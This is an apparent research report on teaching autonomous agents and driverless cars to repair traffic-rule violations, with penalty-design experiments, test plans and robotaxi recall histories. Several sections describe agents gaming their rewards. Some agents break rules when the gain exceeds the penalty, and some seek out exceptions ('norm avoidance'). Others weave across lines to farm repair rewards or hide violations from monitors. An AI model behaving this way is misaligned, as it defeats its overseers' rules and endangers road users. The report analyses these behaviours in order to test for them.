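In another test, the merchant's most important duty was to reach the market before sunset, and avoiding danger came second. Given only the ban on danger, it circled near home until time ran out. Given both norms, it went through the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, and stayed out of the second. The penalties were 15.5 for missing the sunset deadline and 57.5 for danger. The more important norm has the smaller penalty because each penalty only has to be large enough to make the right policy the best one, so an auditor cannot tell from the penalties which norm has priority.

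Neufeld and colleagues prove that any policy that is optimal under the computed penalties breaks the top-ranked norm as rarely as possible, then the next norm as rarely as possible given that, and so on. Without a ranking, a comparable guarantee requires every situation to offer an action that is best for all the norms at once. Ranking removes this requirement because the higher-ranked norm takes priority when two conflict.

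The agent also has to find the optimal policy, which training may not achieve. "As rarely as possible" refers to a discounted average, so it allows an occasional violation and gives less weight to later ones. The calculation requires a model of how the environment responds to each action, and it takes a lot of time and memory. The sunset example, with two norms on a small map, took about two and a half hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

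The agent learns a separate estimate of future violations for each norm, so a designer can switch a norm off without retraining, though the penalties may need recalculating. In a test, the merchant was permitted to take wood only after 15 steps. It left the first tree alone and took wood from the second. This feature would be useful for cars, which might change their line-crossing rule in a similar way when they drive from one country into another.

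### Pac-Man with a duty to make amends

The merchant's estimates fit in a table, but a game with many more possible situations needs neural networks. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues combined the inverted bolts with two standard deep-learning algorithms, deep Q-networks and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and tested them in a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man.

Eating a ghost earns 200 points, and a "vegan" norm forbids it. A conflicting norm with higher priority requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100. The best it can do is therefore to eat exactly one. The reparational norm requires it to give up a turn after eating a ghost. These are the average violations per game with PPO:

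| Norms in training | No ghost eaten in time | Ghosts eaten despite the ban | Turns not given up | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 3.64 | 3.39 | 85% |
| Ban only | – | 0.005 | – | 89% |
| Ban and duty to eat | 0.036 | 1.03 | – | 82% |
| Ban, duty to eat and duty to give up a turn | 0.033 | 1.10 | 0.003 | 90% |

In the last row, the agent ate about 1.1 ghosts per game and failed to do its duty afterwards about three times per thousand ghosts eaten. That is a good result, although the repair takes only one action and nothing in the game blocks it.

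The choice of algorithm mattered a lot. With the ban and the duty to eat, the deep Q-network failed to eat a ghost in time in 41% of games and won only 18%. With the reparational norm added, it always gave up a turn when required and won 77% of games.

Calculating exact penalties is not feasible in Pac-Man, so Neufeld and colleagues trained agents with different penalties and compared the results to find good ones. They also relaxed the strict ranking of norms, under which a self-driving car could stay in its garage permanently to avoid any risk of a collision. Under their measure, a large improvement on a minor norm can outweigh a slight worsening on a major one.

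The search ran 100 trials for each set of norms, with five agents per trial. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on a single processor core, so a full search takes about 2,500 core-hours. Each set had at most three norms, whereas traffic codes contain hundreds, but Neufeld and colleagues expect a larger set to need only modestly more trials.

Perception is a greater obstacle. Agents that learned from images of the game obeyed the ban when it was the only norm, with fewer than one violation per thousand games. But training from images failed for every set of norms that contained the conflict, including the only set with a reparational norm. One reason is that the penalty for not eating a ghost arrives long after the mistake. Even in the successful cases, the automaton received a signal from the game when Pac-Man had eaten a ghost. A car would have to detect its own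 violations, and false alarms during training would penalize it for lawful driving.

### Learning to cross a solid line

In *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained simulated cars to handle blocked lanes. They created 1,000 scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA and used 800 for training. In each, an object blocks the car's lane somewhere along an 80-metre route, and the car has to leave the lane to get past. The car's input is a small colour image of the road from above.

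The reward has these main parts:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaches the end of the route in its own lane | +60 |
| Reaches the end outside its own lane | +10 |
| Drives slower than 10 km/h or faster than 50 km/h | −1 per metre |
| Leaves its lane | −1 per metre, or −0.1 near an obstacle |
| Leaves the road | −1 per metre, or −0.1 near an obstacle |

Collisions have a separate penalty, which stays the same near obstacles. The lane penalty is also multiplied by a scaling factor. If that factor is 1, the car loses 40 points for driving 40 metres outside the lane, but only 4 if it is near an obstacle. The extra 50 points for finishing in the correct lane reward the car for returning. It receives them only once, at the end, so it cannot gain more by weaving in and out.

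The cars first practised ordinary driving and then trained on the blocked lanes. Bogdoll and colleagues compared four variants:

| Car's output | Lower penalties near obstacles? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration and steering commands | No | Failed to learn the task |
| Acceleration and steering commands | Yes | No clear improvement |
| A short path to follow | No | Much better |
| A short path to follow | Yes | Best, but some scenarios still failed |

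They tested the variants that output a path with only one of their two learning algorithms, DreamerV3. Having the car choose a path made more difference than relaxing the rules, which helped only when the car also chose a path.

In most of the failures, the car returned to its lane too early. The reward may encourage this, because the penalty for staying out of the lane rises tenfold if the lower penalty ends while the car is still beside the obstacle. A monitor has the same problem if its exception ends when the car draws level with the van.

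During training, the simulator signals the reward function when an obstacle is near. This is a reasonable shortcut, but every blocked lane in the benchmark requires a crossing, so the car gets no practice at deciding when to wait. It could learn to go round anything stationary, including the last car in a queue. The rules also don't require a clear view of oncoming traffic, as the Queensland and British exceptions do in some form.

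Bogdoll and colleagues also wrongly describe passing a blocked lane as an exception in German law. The law has no such exception for crossing a solid line, so the manoeuvre their agent learned would usually be a violation in Germany.

### Preferences, probabilities and demonstrations

An agent can also cross a line without learning to. Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025), in *Normative active inference*, simulated a car that chooses actions according to what it expects and prefers to observe. Other drivers honk if the car crosses a solid line, and it prefers not to hear honking. It also prefers the right-hand lane, strongly if it hears a siren and mildly otherwise.

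The car behaved as intended in seven conditions with different lines and sirens. It stayed put at a solid line when there was no siren and crossed to make way for an emergency vehicle when there was a siren, despite the honking. Constant and colleagues set all these preferences by hand, so the result shows that the method can represent an exception. The simulation does not include a duty to return.

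In *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Makarova and Abbas (2025) express a duty as a constraint, such as "reach the goal with probability at least 0.85", instead of including it in the reward. Their algorithm starts with a policy that meets the constraint and changes one action at a time to increase the reward, considering only changes that still meet the constraint.

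The researchers tested the method on two models, one with four states and one with six. It found the best policy in the smaller model but ended up with a worse one in the larger. Random exploration helped, although for one constraint no more than 42 of 100 runs found the best policy. The researchers leave conflicts between norms for later work.

If the goal is already out of reach, the algorithm allows every action, so it gives no guidance after an irreversible failure. Its check on each policy change, as printed, can also approve a policy that violates the constraint. Suppose a car across the line can return now or continue for one more step and then face the same choice, and continuing earns more. Its current policy is to return. Continuing once and then following that policy still gets the car back, so the change passes the check. But the new policy is to continue every time, so the car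 never returns. The proof that the algorithm always respects the constraint does not account for such loops.

In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little have an agent learn norms by watching others shop in a simulated supermarket. If every shopper does the same thing in a situation, the agent treats it as a duty, and it treats actions it has not seen as forbidden. This makes learning fast and prevents violations while the agent practises. But the shoppers never break a norm, so the agent has no example of what to do after a violation, such as ending up outside with unpaid goods.

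### What transfers from grid worlds to driving

The penalty design should transfer well because separate penalties and resetting automata do not depend on the merchant's map. But the computed penalties and the guarantee do depend on it, and nobody can list every situation a car might meet.

Training also has to include enough violations. The merchant had to pass through one dangerous area, and Pac-Man had to eat a ghost to satisfy its most important norm, so both agents practised recovering from a violation in nearly every game. A car that seldom crosses a line unlawfully would get little practice at returning. Its trainers could start many simulated drives with the car already across the line, at different speeds and in different traffic. They could also start drives just after another driver has taken away the car's gap.

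A low average violation rate is not enough when a single violation can cause severe harm. If a fleet made 1,000 unlawful crossings a day and neglected the repair as often as the Pac-Man agent did, about three cars a day would fail to return properly. That rate might be tolerable for late returns on an empty road, but not for driving off with someone trapped under the car. The rule to stay still after hitting a person should therefore be a hard constraint outside the learned policy, so that no reward can outweigh it. Testers also have to look for agents that avoid penalties by preventing a norm from ever applying.

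For less severe breaches, it makes sense to use the norms in training and keep a supervisor running on the road. Neufeld reports that in earlier experiments, an agent with both faced fewer situations where a violation was inevitable and did better at its main task than with the supervisor alone. If constant checking takes too long, the theorem prover can run only when the agent breaks a norm. It can then record which norms applied and what else the agent could have done, which an investigator cannot read from a neural network.

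## Testing behaviour after a violation and guarding against exploitation

Most traffic-rule tests start with the vehicle driving lawfully, and many fail a run at the first violation regardless of what the vehicle does next. A vehicle can therefore pass them without anyone learning how it behaves after breaking a rule. To check a reparational norm, a tester has to cause the violation on purpose and score what follows. The tester also has to look for vehicles that exploit the rules, either by breaking a rule when the benefit outweighs the penalty or by deliberately creating the conditions for an exception.

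### How ordinary scores hide recovery

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich et al., 2026) tested 17 planners on simulated roads with 34 kinds of traffic sign. A run passes only if the car reaches its destination without violating the target sign. Planners with no explicit traffic rules passed 2.9% to 9.0% of the time, and one that the researchers trained on lawful driving passed 72.3% of the time. This is a good test of whether a planner obeys signs, but a car that enters a no-entry road, notices and backs out safely scores zero, the same as one that drives on to the end.

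The test scenarios vary the starting lane, speed and traffic, but not whether the car has already broken a rule. Smirnova and colleagues did train their planner on views from 1 metre off course, so that it would learn to get back.

Other scores take the length of a violation into account. Hajieghrary and colleagues rate compliance with each rule by the share of time steps without a violation:

> compliance = 100 × (1 − steps in violation / all steps)

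Suppose car A crosses a solid line 5 seconds into a 20-second drive and returns 4 seconds later. Car B crosses at 16 seconds and is still across the line when the drive ends. Both score 80% for time spent complying with the rule, although only car A has returned.

This formula is even less suitable for a reparational norm, which applies only briefly. If a duty to return applies for 4 seconds of a 100-second drive, a car that ignores it completely scores 96%. Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that a rule that rarely applies gets a high score almost automatically, and they use the score only to compare planners on the same scenes.

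### Forcing the violation

In *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas check a reparational norm by pushing the agent into the violation and starting the check from there. In their logic, an agent ought to ensure an outcome if its best policy guarantees it, where "best" means earning the highest expected reward. The check has three steps:

1. Calculate the best policy from a model of the states, actions, probabilities and rewards.
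2. Delete every action that this policy would not take.
3. Use Storm, a program that calculates probabilities in such models, to find out whether the required outcome is likely enough from a chosen starting state.

The starting state is the normal one for an ordinary duty, but for a reparational norm it is a state that the agent reaches by breaking the primary rule.

Their example is the agent described earlier, which ought to head for a checkpoint and, if it ends up near a playground instead, ought to return to the start. The agent is a drone in strong wind. Each move succeeds only 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. The researchers forced it north towards the playground, then verified its duty to return to the start with a probability of at least 60%. They give no separate figures for this check, but a single move back would succeed 70% of the time, which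 is enough.

Forcing a violation matters because a run in which the drone never slips north satisfies the rule "if the drone slips north, it returns" without testing whether the drone would return. If the wind is equally likely to push the drone in each wrong direction, it slips north on one move in ten. But a car might cross a line unlawfully once in thousands of drives, and a tester who waited for that would learn very little about what the car does afterwards.

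In this example, the check covers bad luck but not bad decisions, because the drone's first duty concerns a probability. The drone fulfils that duty by choosing the right move, wherever the wind takes it. The check also examines the best policy in the model, but a trained vehicle may follow a worse one. To account for this, a tester can skip step 1 and use the vehicle's own choices in step 2.

The largest model Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked, of a pole balanced on a cart, had 50,000 states, and each duty took 21 to 25 seconds to check. Traffic has far too many states to check this way, so a tester has to sample them in a simulator. A script can steer the car across the line and then return control to the car's software. This is better than starting the simulation with the car already over the line, because the software can record the crossing, and a reparational norm may depend on that record.

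### A test plan for the three situations

The figures below are starting points that a developer would have to adjust to the local law and the vehicle:

| Situation | Starting states | Pass criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Solid line | Partly or fully across with no exception; oncoming traffic near, far or absent | Returns within 2 seconds of the first safe opportunity; no second crossing in the next 30 seconds; log shows a violation |
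| Cut-in at 30 m/s | Gap 5, 10 or 25 metres short; next car 20 or 40 metres behind, or absent | Restores the gap within 2.2, 3.2 or 5 seconds and keeps it for 10; brakes at 2 m/s² or less unless a crash is imminent |
| Collision | Dummy under, against or clear of the car; connection to the operator working or down | Stays still until someone releases it; calls the emergency services; saves the recording |

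The cut-in deadlines are calculated from the shortfall and a braking limit of 2 m/s². At that limit, the ego vehicle takes 5 seconds to recover a shortfall of 25 metres and slows by 10 m/s. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the gap between them shrinks by 15 metres. A car that started 20 metres behind would end up 5 metres away, so the tester should allow 10 seconds in runs with a car that close. For the solid line, the tester can identify the first safe opportunity after the run, when the movements of all the other vehicles are known.

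In every run, the tester should record:

- **Time to recover**, from the start of the violation until the vehicle complies and keeps complying.
- **Extent**, as both the worst moment and the total over time.
- **New violations**, including any danger to the vehicles behind.
- **Notification**, meaning whether the right people received an accurate account in time.

These results should stay separate, because a car that recovers quickly in 99 runs and hits a motorcyclist in the hundredth will still have a short average recovery time.

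A tester who sees no failures in about 300 independent runs can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1% in the situations sampled. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such runs.

### False triggers and missed triggers

A duty can also take effect at the wrong time. After a false trigger, the vehicle repairs a violation that never happened. After a missed trigger, it carries on as if nothing were wrong. Both need their own tests:

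| Duty | Test for a false trigger | Test for a missed trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the lane | A lawful crossing under an exception | Worn paint or a dirty camera |
| Restore the gap | A car that drifts towards the lane but stays out | A motorcycle that cuts in |
| Stay still after hitting someone | A pothole or a kerb | Light contact with a dummy that tracking has just lost |

The acceptable balance between false and missed triggers depends on the duty. Stopping for a pothole causes some delay, while driving off with a person underneath could kill them, so many false triggers of the duty not to drive off are acceptable if they prevent one missed trigger.

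*Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (Jian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to avoid both missing laws that apply and applying laws that don't. A language model was used to match 310 Chinese legal provisions to the traffic situations in which they apply. Without extra training, the model found 96% of the correct matches, but only 19% of the matches it proposed were correct. For example, it often matched intersections with provisions that merely mention traffic lights. After ordinary fine-tuning, 87% of its proposals were correct, but it found only 39% of the correct matches. The paper's own method, which learns a short prompt for each type of situation, found 95% of the correct matches, but still only 76% of its proposals were correct.

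### What violation monitors record

Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, built an onboard monitor that checks whether the vehicle complies with Chinese traffic law. They divided the 25 articles about driving into 93 rules, each with a trigger that determines whether the rule applies and a test for compliance. They tested six of the articles on recordings of more than 80,000 road users, mostly human drivers.

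Vague rules needed thresholds. For instance, drivers may not drive "over or on" a lane line, but they have to when changing lanes. In 99% of the recorded lane changes, the vehicle took at most 6 seconds to cross the line, so the monitor reports a violation when a vehicle stays on the line longer than that.

Two other thresholds led to opposite kinds of error. The one for changing lanes too close to the car behind produced 160 false alarms and missed 8 violations, while the one for turning left across oncoming traffic produced 9 false alarms and missed 42 violations. Yu and colleagues say that a monitor for government enforcement should have few false alarms, so the left-turn threshold suits that use better. A monitor that triggers repairs may need to miss few violations, even if it produces more false alarms.

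They also staged three violations with an automated commercial vehicle, but to test detection, not recovery. In one, the vehicle came within 50 metres of the vehicle ahead at 23.3 seconds and the violation lasted until 32.5 seconds, so the monitor records duration. But the violation ended when the vehicle changed lanes, and a recovery score would have to distinguish that from restoring the gap. In another, the vehicle moved onto a lane line at 30 seconds and the alarm came at 36, so a tester who started timing at the alarm would miss the first 6 seconds.

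Sometimes a vehicle cannot recover from a violation. In the motorway recordings, 95% of the vehicles that the monitor checked for speed broke the rule, largely because congestion kept them below the minimum. A test should not penalise a car for failing to reach 100 km/h when traffic prevents it.

*No driver, No Regulation?* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, proposes a future module that would cancel some violations so that they do not leave the planner with an unsolvable problem. But cancelling a violation could also cancel the duty to repair it. It would be safer to keep the violation on record and give the planner a new target, such as returning to the lane.

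### What ScenicRules measures

*ScenicRules* combines 19 driving rules with 227 simulated scenarios, of which 200 cover common manoeuvres and 27 recreate dangerous situations from Californian collision reports. The researchers tested a rule-based planner and a learned policy. For each scenario, a search program tried 30 variations in details such as speed to find failures.

The agents broke at least one rule in 77% to 99% of these runs, depending on the agent and the type of scenario. The program was searching for failures and the rules include passenger comfort, so these figures do not estimate how often the agents would break traffic law on a road. The learned policy had a higher average error than the rule-based planner in common scenarios but a lower one in near-accidents.

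Some individual scores depend on whether and when the car recovers. The score for driving on the wrong side of the road adds up the overlap over time, so returning sooner lowers it. But the speed score depends only on the largest excess. The overall error value adds a fixed weight for each broken rule, so it is the same whether the car returns immediately or never returns.

Neither the *ScenicRules* benchmark nor the monitor of Yu and colleagues has a separate score for recovery. Adding one to *ScenicRules* should be fairly easy, since each rule is a short program that takes the whole run as input. The tester would also have to write scenarios that start with the car already breaking a rule.

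The ranking of the rules also matched people's preferences between pairs of drives 81% of the time. In one scenario, pedestrians walked up close to the car. The rules favoured swerving away to restore the distance, but most people preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had caused the breach. A test of cut-ins should likewise record which vehicle reduced the gap, and should not reward restoring it abruptly.

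### When breaking the rule is the cheaper route

A vehicle can pass every recovery test and still break rules too often. Suppose crossing a solid line saves time worth 15 points, the penalty is 10 points, and returning loses no points. The vehicle gains 5 points each time it crosses and returns, so it will learn to do both. If the penalty were 16, the vehicle would lose 1 point each time.

The penalty has to be higher if the monitor misses some violations:

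| Penalty | Violations detected | Average result of crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | All | +5 |
| 16 | All | −1 |
| 16 | Half | +7 |
| 31 | Half | −0.5 |

In general, crossing does not pay if:

> penalty × chance of detection > gain

Delay also weakens the penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty that arrives ten steps later would have to exceed 43 points to outweigh an immediate gain of 15 points. The penalties in inverted restraining bolts likewise had to exceed what the merchant could gain.

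Rewarding a vehicle for correcting a violation can encourage it to commit more. If it loses 10 points for crossing a lane line and earns 12 for returning to its lane, it can raise its score by weaving across the line, even on an empty road. Returning should stop the penalty from growing, but it should not earn points that the vehicle could not have earned by staying in its lane.

A very high penalty may deter the vehicle from swerving across the line to avoid a crash, unless avoiding the crash has higher priority. It also increases the incentive to hide a violation if the vehicle can influence what the monitor detects, so the monitor should be separate from the learned policy.

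To find out whether a vehicle will break a rule when the gain outweighs the penalty, a tester can vary how much time the violation saves. Smirnova and colleagues already have maps with a short prohibited route and a longer lawful one. The standard planners they tested almost always failed, but those planners had no explicit traffic rules, so the failures do not show that they weighed a penalty against a gain. With a planner that knows the rules, the tester could lengthen the lawful route step by step. If the planner obeys the sign when the detour takes one minute and ignores it when the detour takes five, it is weighing the penalty against the time saved.

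### Making the exception apply

A vehicle can also get around a rule without breaking it by making an exception apply. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this "norm avoidance". In one version of the Pac-Man game, Pac-Man may not eat ghosts, except for an orange ghost beside it, which it may eat to protect itself. Since eating ghosts earns points, Pac-Man has an incentive to seek out orange ghosts.

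In Alcaraz's terms, an exception "defeats" a norm. If an agent then does what the norm would have forbidden, this counts as norm avoidance unless one of two excuses applies:

1. An outside cause defeated the norm, and the agent had no compliant way to reach its goal.
2. The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and every compliant path would have defeated it.

The printed definition counts an act as avoidance if at least one of the two excuses fails, so both are required. But the car's behaviour in the first test case below, which Alcaraz considers correct, would then count as avoidance. The accompanying explanation also fits the version given here.

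An agent is responsible for defeating a norm if another available action would have made this less likely. Alcaraz built six small test cases, with no randomness, from three factors:

| Case | What defeats the norm | Compliant route to the goal? | Second goal? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside cause | No | No | The road is blocked, so a car may use the pavement |
| 2 | Outside cause | Yes | No | The same, but with a longer way round |
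| 3 | Agent | No | No | An energy system uses too little shared power so that it may buy and store more |
| 4 | Agent | No | Yes | The same, but it gives the unused power to neighbours |
| 5 | Agent | Yes | No | A tram waits for extra passengers, then may speed because it is late |
| 6 | Agent | Yes | Yes | The same at a busy stop, where serving more passengers is a goal |

Alcaraz compared an agent that only maximises reward with three others that apply a list of priorities:

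| Agent | Priorities, highest first | Correct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Reward | 1 of 6 |
| Lex | Avoid violations; avoid using exceptions that it caused; reward | 4 of 6 |
| Lex-C | As Lex, but before reward: reach goals; comply even where an exception applies | 5 of 6 |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but may use an exception that it caused while lawfully pursuing another goal | 6 of 6 |

In case 2, Lex drives on the pavement because it did not cause the blockage, while Lex-C takes a longer route. In case 4, Lex-O gives power to the neighbours and then buys more. Alcaraz considers this behaviour correct, but anyone who disagrees can use Lex-C.

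Six cases built around the definition are a reasonable first check, but they provide little evidence about traffic. Lex-C and Lex-O also depend on the designer's list of goals. If the list includes a goal that conveniently triggers an exception, Lex-O may treat the exception as a side effect.

Alcaraz points out that the methods also do not cover agents that defeat norms for one another. Suppose a robotaxi in Great Britain stops in its lane to pick up a passenger. The next robotaxi from the same fleet may then cross the solid line to pass it, because the rule has an exception for stationary vehicles. Each car's record looks acceptable on its own, so a tester has to examine the whole fleet.

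One way to detect norm avoidance is to train two otherwise identical versions of the vehicle, one with the exception and one without. If the version with the exception meets blocked lanes more often, it has probably learned to seek them out.

### Whether paying makes the act acceptable

Whether a penalty of 10 is too low for a gain of 15 depends on the penalty's purpose. Suppose the violation does 10 points of harm and the penalty goes to the person harmed. That person is fully compensated, and the vehicle's owner is 5 points better off. Raising the penalty to 16 would prevent an exchange that leaves nobody worse off. Some rules do let people choose between complying and compensating, such as a contract that lets a customer pay late with interest.

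Traffic penalties rarely meet these conditions. A fine usually goes to the state, not to the cyclist whom the car endangered, and no payment can undo a death. The fine may also be too low to deter a fleet. Most human drivers have other reasons to obey, such as conscience or fear of a crash, but software that accounts only for the fine does not, and a company may find it cheaper to pay than to change the software. Even Governatori, who counts a compensated violation as legal, ranks it below compliance.

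The case against treating a penalty as a price is much stronger for rules that protect people on the road. In training, the penalty for breaking these rules should therefore be large enough to make the vehicle obey, even if it exceeds the average harm. To decide whether the penalty for breaking a lower-stakes rule is a price, a developer can look at how the authority treats someone who breaks the rule regularly and always pays. A toll operator will keep serving such a customer, but a driver who keeps committing traffic offences can lose their licence. Jian and colleagues note that violations by Tesla's driver-assistance system in China exposed drivers to penalty points and possible suspension.

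## Tickets, notices and recalls after driverless cars break traffic rules

After one robotaxi breaks a traffic rule, the company that runs it can change the software in every vehicle to prevent a repeat, whereas a human driver who gets a ticket can change only their own driving. Regulators are starting to require such updates, but new software does not always remove the cause. In two of the three cases below, similar violations continued after the company had updated its whole fleet.

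### Who answers for a car without a driver

California's traffic law used to apply only to human drivers. AutoSpies (2026) explains that police could cite a driverless car for illegal parking but not for a moving violation. In September 2025, an officer in San Bruno saw a Waymo robotaxi make an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because the car had no driver.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Since 1 July, an officer who sees an alleged violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) says the manufacturer must respond within 72 hours. A notice carries no fine, but the company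 must report details of the incident, according to Wheelfront. If public safety requires it, the department can then limit the fleet's size, speed, operating area and the weather it drives in, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. A notice is therefore most useful as evidence for a later restriction.

Texas closed this gap earlier with a 2017 law that treats the owner of the driving system as the vehicle's operator when authorities assess compliance with traffic law, so there is someone to cite.

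NHTSA does not enforce traffic rules, but it can act when a vehicle's behaviour amounts to a safety defect, which the manufacturer must then remedy through a recall. For robotaxis, the remedy is usually a software update installed without a dealer visit. NHTSA often starts with a preliminary evaluation. If it later doubts that a recall worked, it can open a recall query.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the company behind an authorised vehicle responsible for how it drives, and generally gives the person in the driving seat immunity from prosecution for how the vehicle drove itself. The government can fine the company, order it to take specified steps, or suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation. It can also issue a "redress notice", a reparational norm that requires the company to put right or compensate for the harm. As of 2025, the government aimed to implement the full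 scheme in the second half of 2027.

### Robotaxis that passed stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until the lights are off and the arm is retracted. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too early. Waymo explains in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars had a rule against holding up priority vehicles, including buses. New software changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements, and some of them wrongly calculated that they were in the school bus's way and drove on.

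The car wrongly detected that it was blocking the bus, and it mistakenly prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped. Waymo's fix changed that priority, which should help even when the car makes the same detection error again.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the software; most of the fleet gets it in mid-September |
| 22 September | In the first case that Waymo links to the fault, a car slows to 5 mph for a bus and drives on |
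| 17 October | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation |
| 5–17 November | Waymo updates all 3,067 affected vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car passes another bus in Austin, Texas, as pupils board |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a recall query into 2,895 vehicles |

Waymo's own monitoring found the September case, but outsiders supplied much of the other evidence. School buses in Austin carry cameras that record vehicles passing the stop arm. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault, all from before the update was complete. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reports that the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by mid-January. According to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about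 its software updates. Some of those cars may not yet have had the new version.

The January violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal accident investigators, describes a car that stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Changing the order of two rules could not have prevented that. The car would have needed to repeat the question when the answer contradicted its cameras.

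Some violations also seem to have happened before Waymo released the faulty software that it later recalled. Schools in Atlanta told Education Week (2026) that they had recorded nine violations since May 2025, three months before the release.

The recall query will examine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. The violations therefore continued, but the fix may still have reduced them. The period after the update was about four times as long as the time the faulty software had been in use, so most incidents could fall after the update even if they had become half as common. The totals are confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software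 Fix* (2026). Waymo told reporters that it had received no citations since March, which is encouraging, but that period includes the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to notice the violation.

### Crossing the centre line near junctions

Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox had a problem much closer to the solid-line example. On 26 August 2025, one of its cars made too wide a right turn, crossed partly into the opposite lane and stopped in front of oncoming traffic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) records that Zoox then searched its driving data and found 62 unnecessary crossings by 5 December, about four a week, none of which led to a collision.

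Zoox found that its cars crossed the line because the software mislabelled double-parked vehicles, because routes changed unexpectedly, or because the cars were clumsily trying not to block a junction. In the last case, the car broke one rule to avoid breaking another, and sometimes ended up where an oncoming driver might not expect it.

An update on 7 November dealt with some of the causes. Zoox released a second on 19 December and filed a recall of 332 vehicles three days later. That was too soon to tell whether the crossings had stopped, and Zoox promised only to keep monitoring. It counted the crossings it judged "unnecessary", so any later count will depend on which crossings it puts in that category. An engineer could call a crossing to pass a real obstruction necessary in both Queensland and California, even though it might be lawful in Queensland and unlawful in California.

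### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars kept making mistakes at roadworks after the company had tried to fix the problem. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into construction zones six times in April 2026. Waymo restricted freeway driving and made changes before resuming. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane. Some of the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

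Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It updated its cars between 16 and 29 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and recalled 3,871 vehicles. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Slowing the car is a recovery measure, because it applies after the car has entered the zone.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the DMV called the company's driverless freeway operations an "imminent hazard" and barred them. The order took effect on 11 November. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) quotes a DMV spokesman stressing that the incidents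 followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents caused no injuries or collisions, and also paused freeway driving in its other markets.

Waymo then issued another recall, of 4,488 vehicles, over 11 entries into closed lanes. It had no final fix when it filed, and the cars will stay off freeways until it has one, according to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*. On the same day, Waymo issued a separate recall because its cars did not always stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

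### Whether fines have changed anything

The clearest figures on fines concern parking. City data in The Last Driver License Holder's *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (2026) show how many parking tickets Waymo received in San Francisco:

| Period | Tickets | Tickets per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4,178 | 11 |
| 1 January to 17 July 2026 | 4,131 | 21 |

The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 per ticket. Tickets per day nearly doubled, so there is no sign that the fines reduced illegal parking overall. The number of Waymo rides may have grown just as fast, in which case each ride was no more likely to lead to a ticket than before.

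The fines are small for a company of Waymo's size. At the 2026 rate, they come to about $73,000 a month. Waymo completed 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), so the fines cost about 5 cents a ride. Counting only rides in San Francisco would raise the figure, but probably not enough to make Waymo redesign its pick-ups. The Austin school district's tickets were $300 each, so even if it had issued a ticket for each of the 24 violations, the total would have been $7,200.

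Ticket records can still help engineers find a cause. In Austin, 64 of Waymo's 83 tickets came from one parking habit, according to CarScoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026). One software change might therefore prevent about three-quarters of them.

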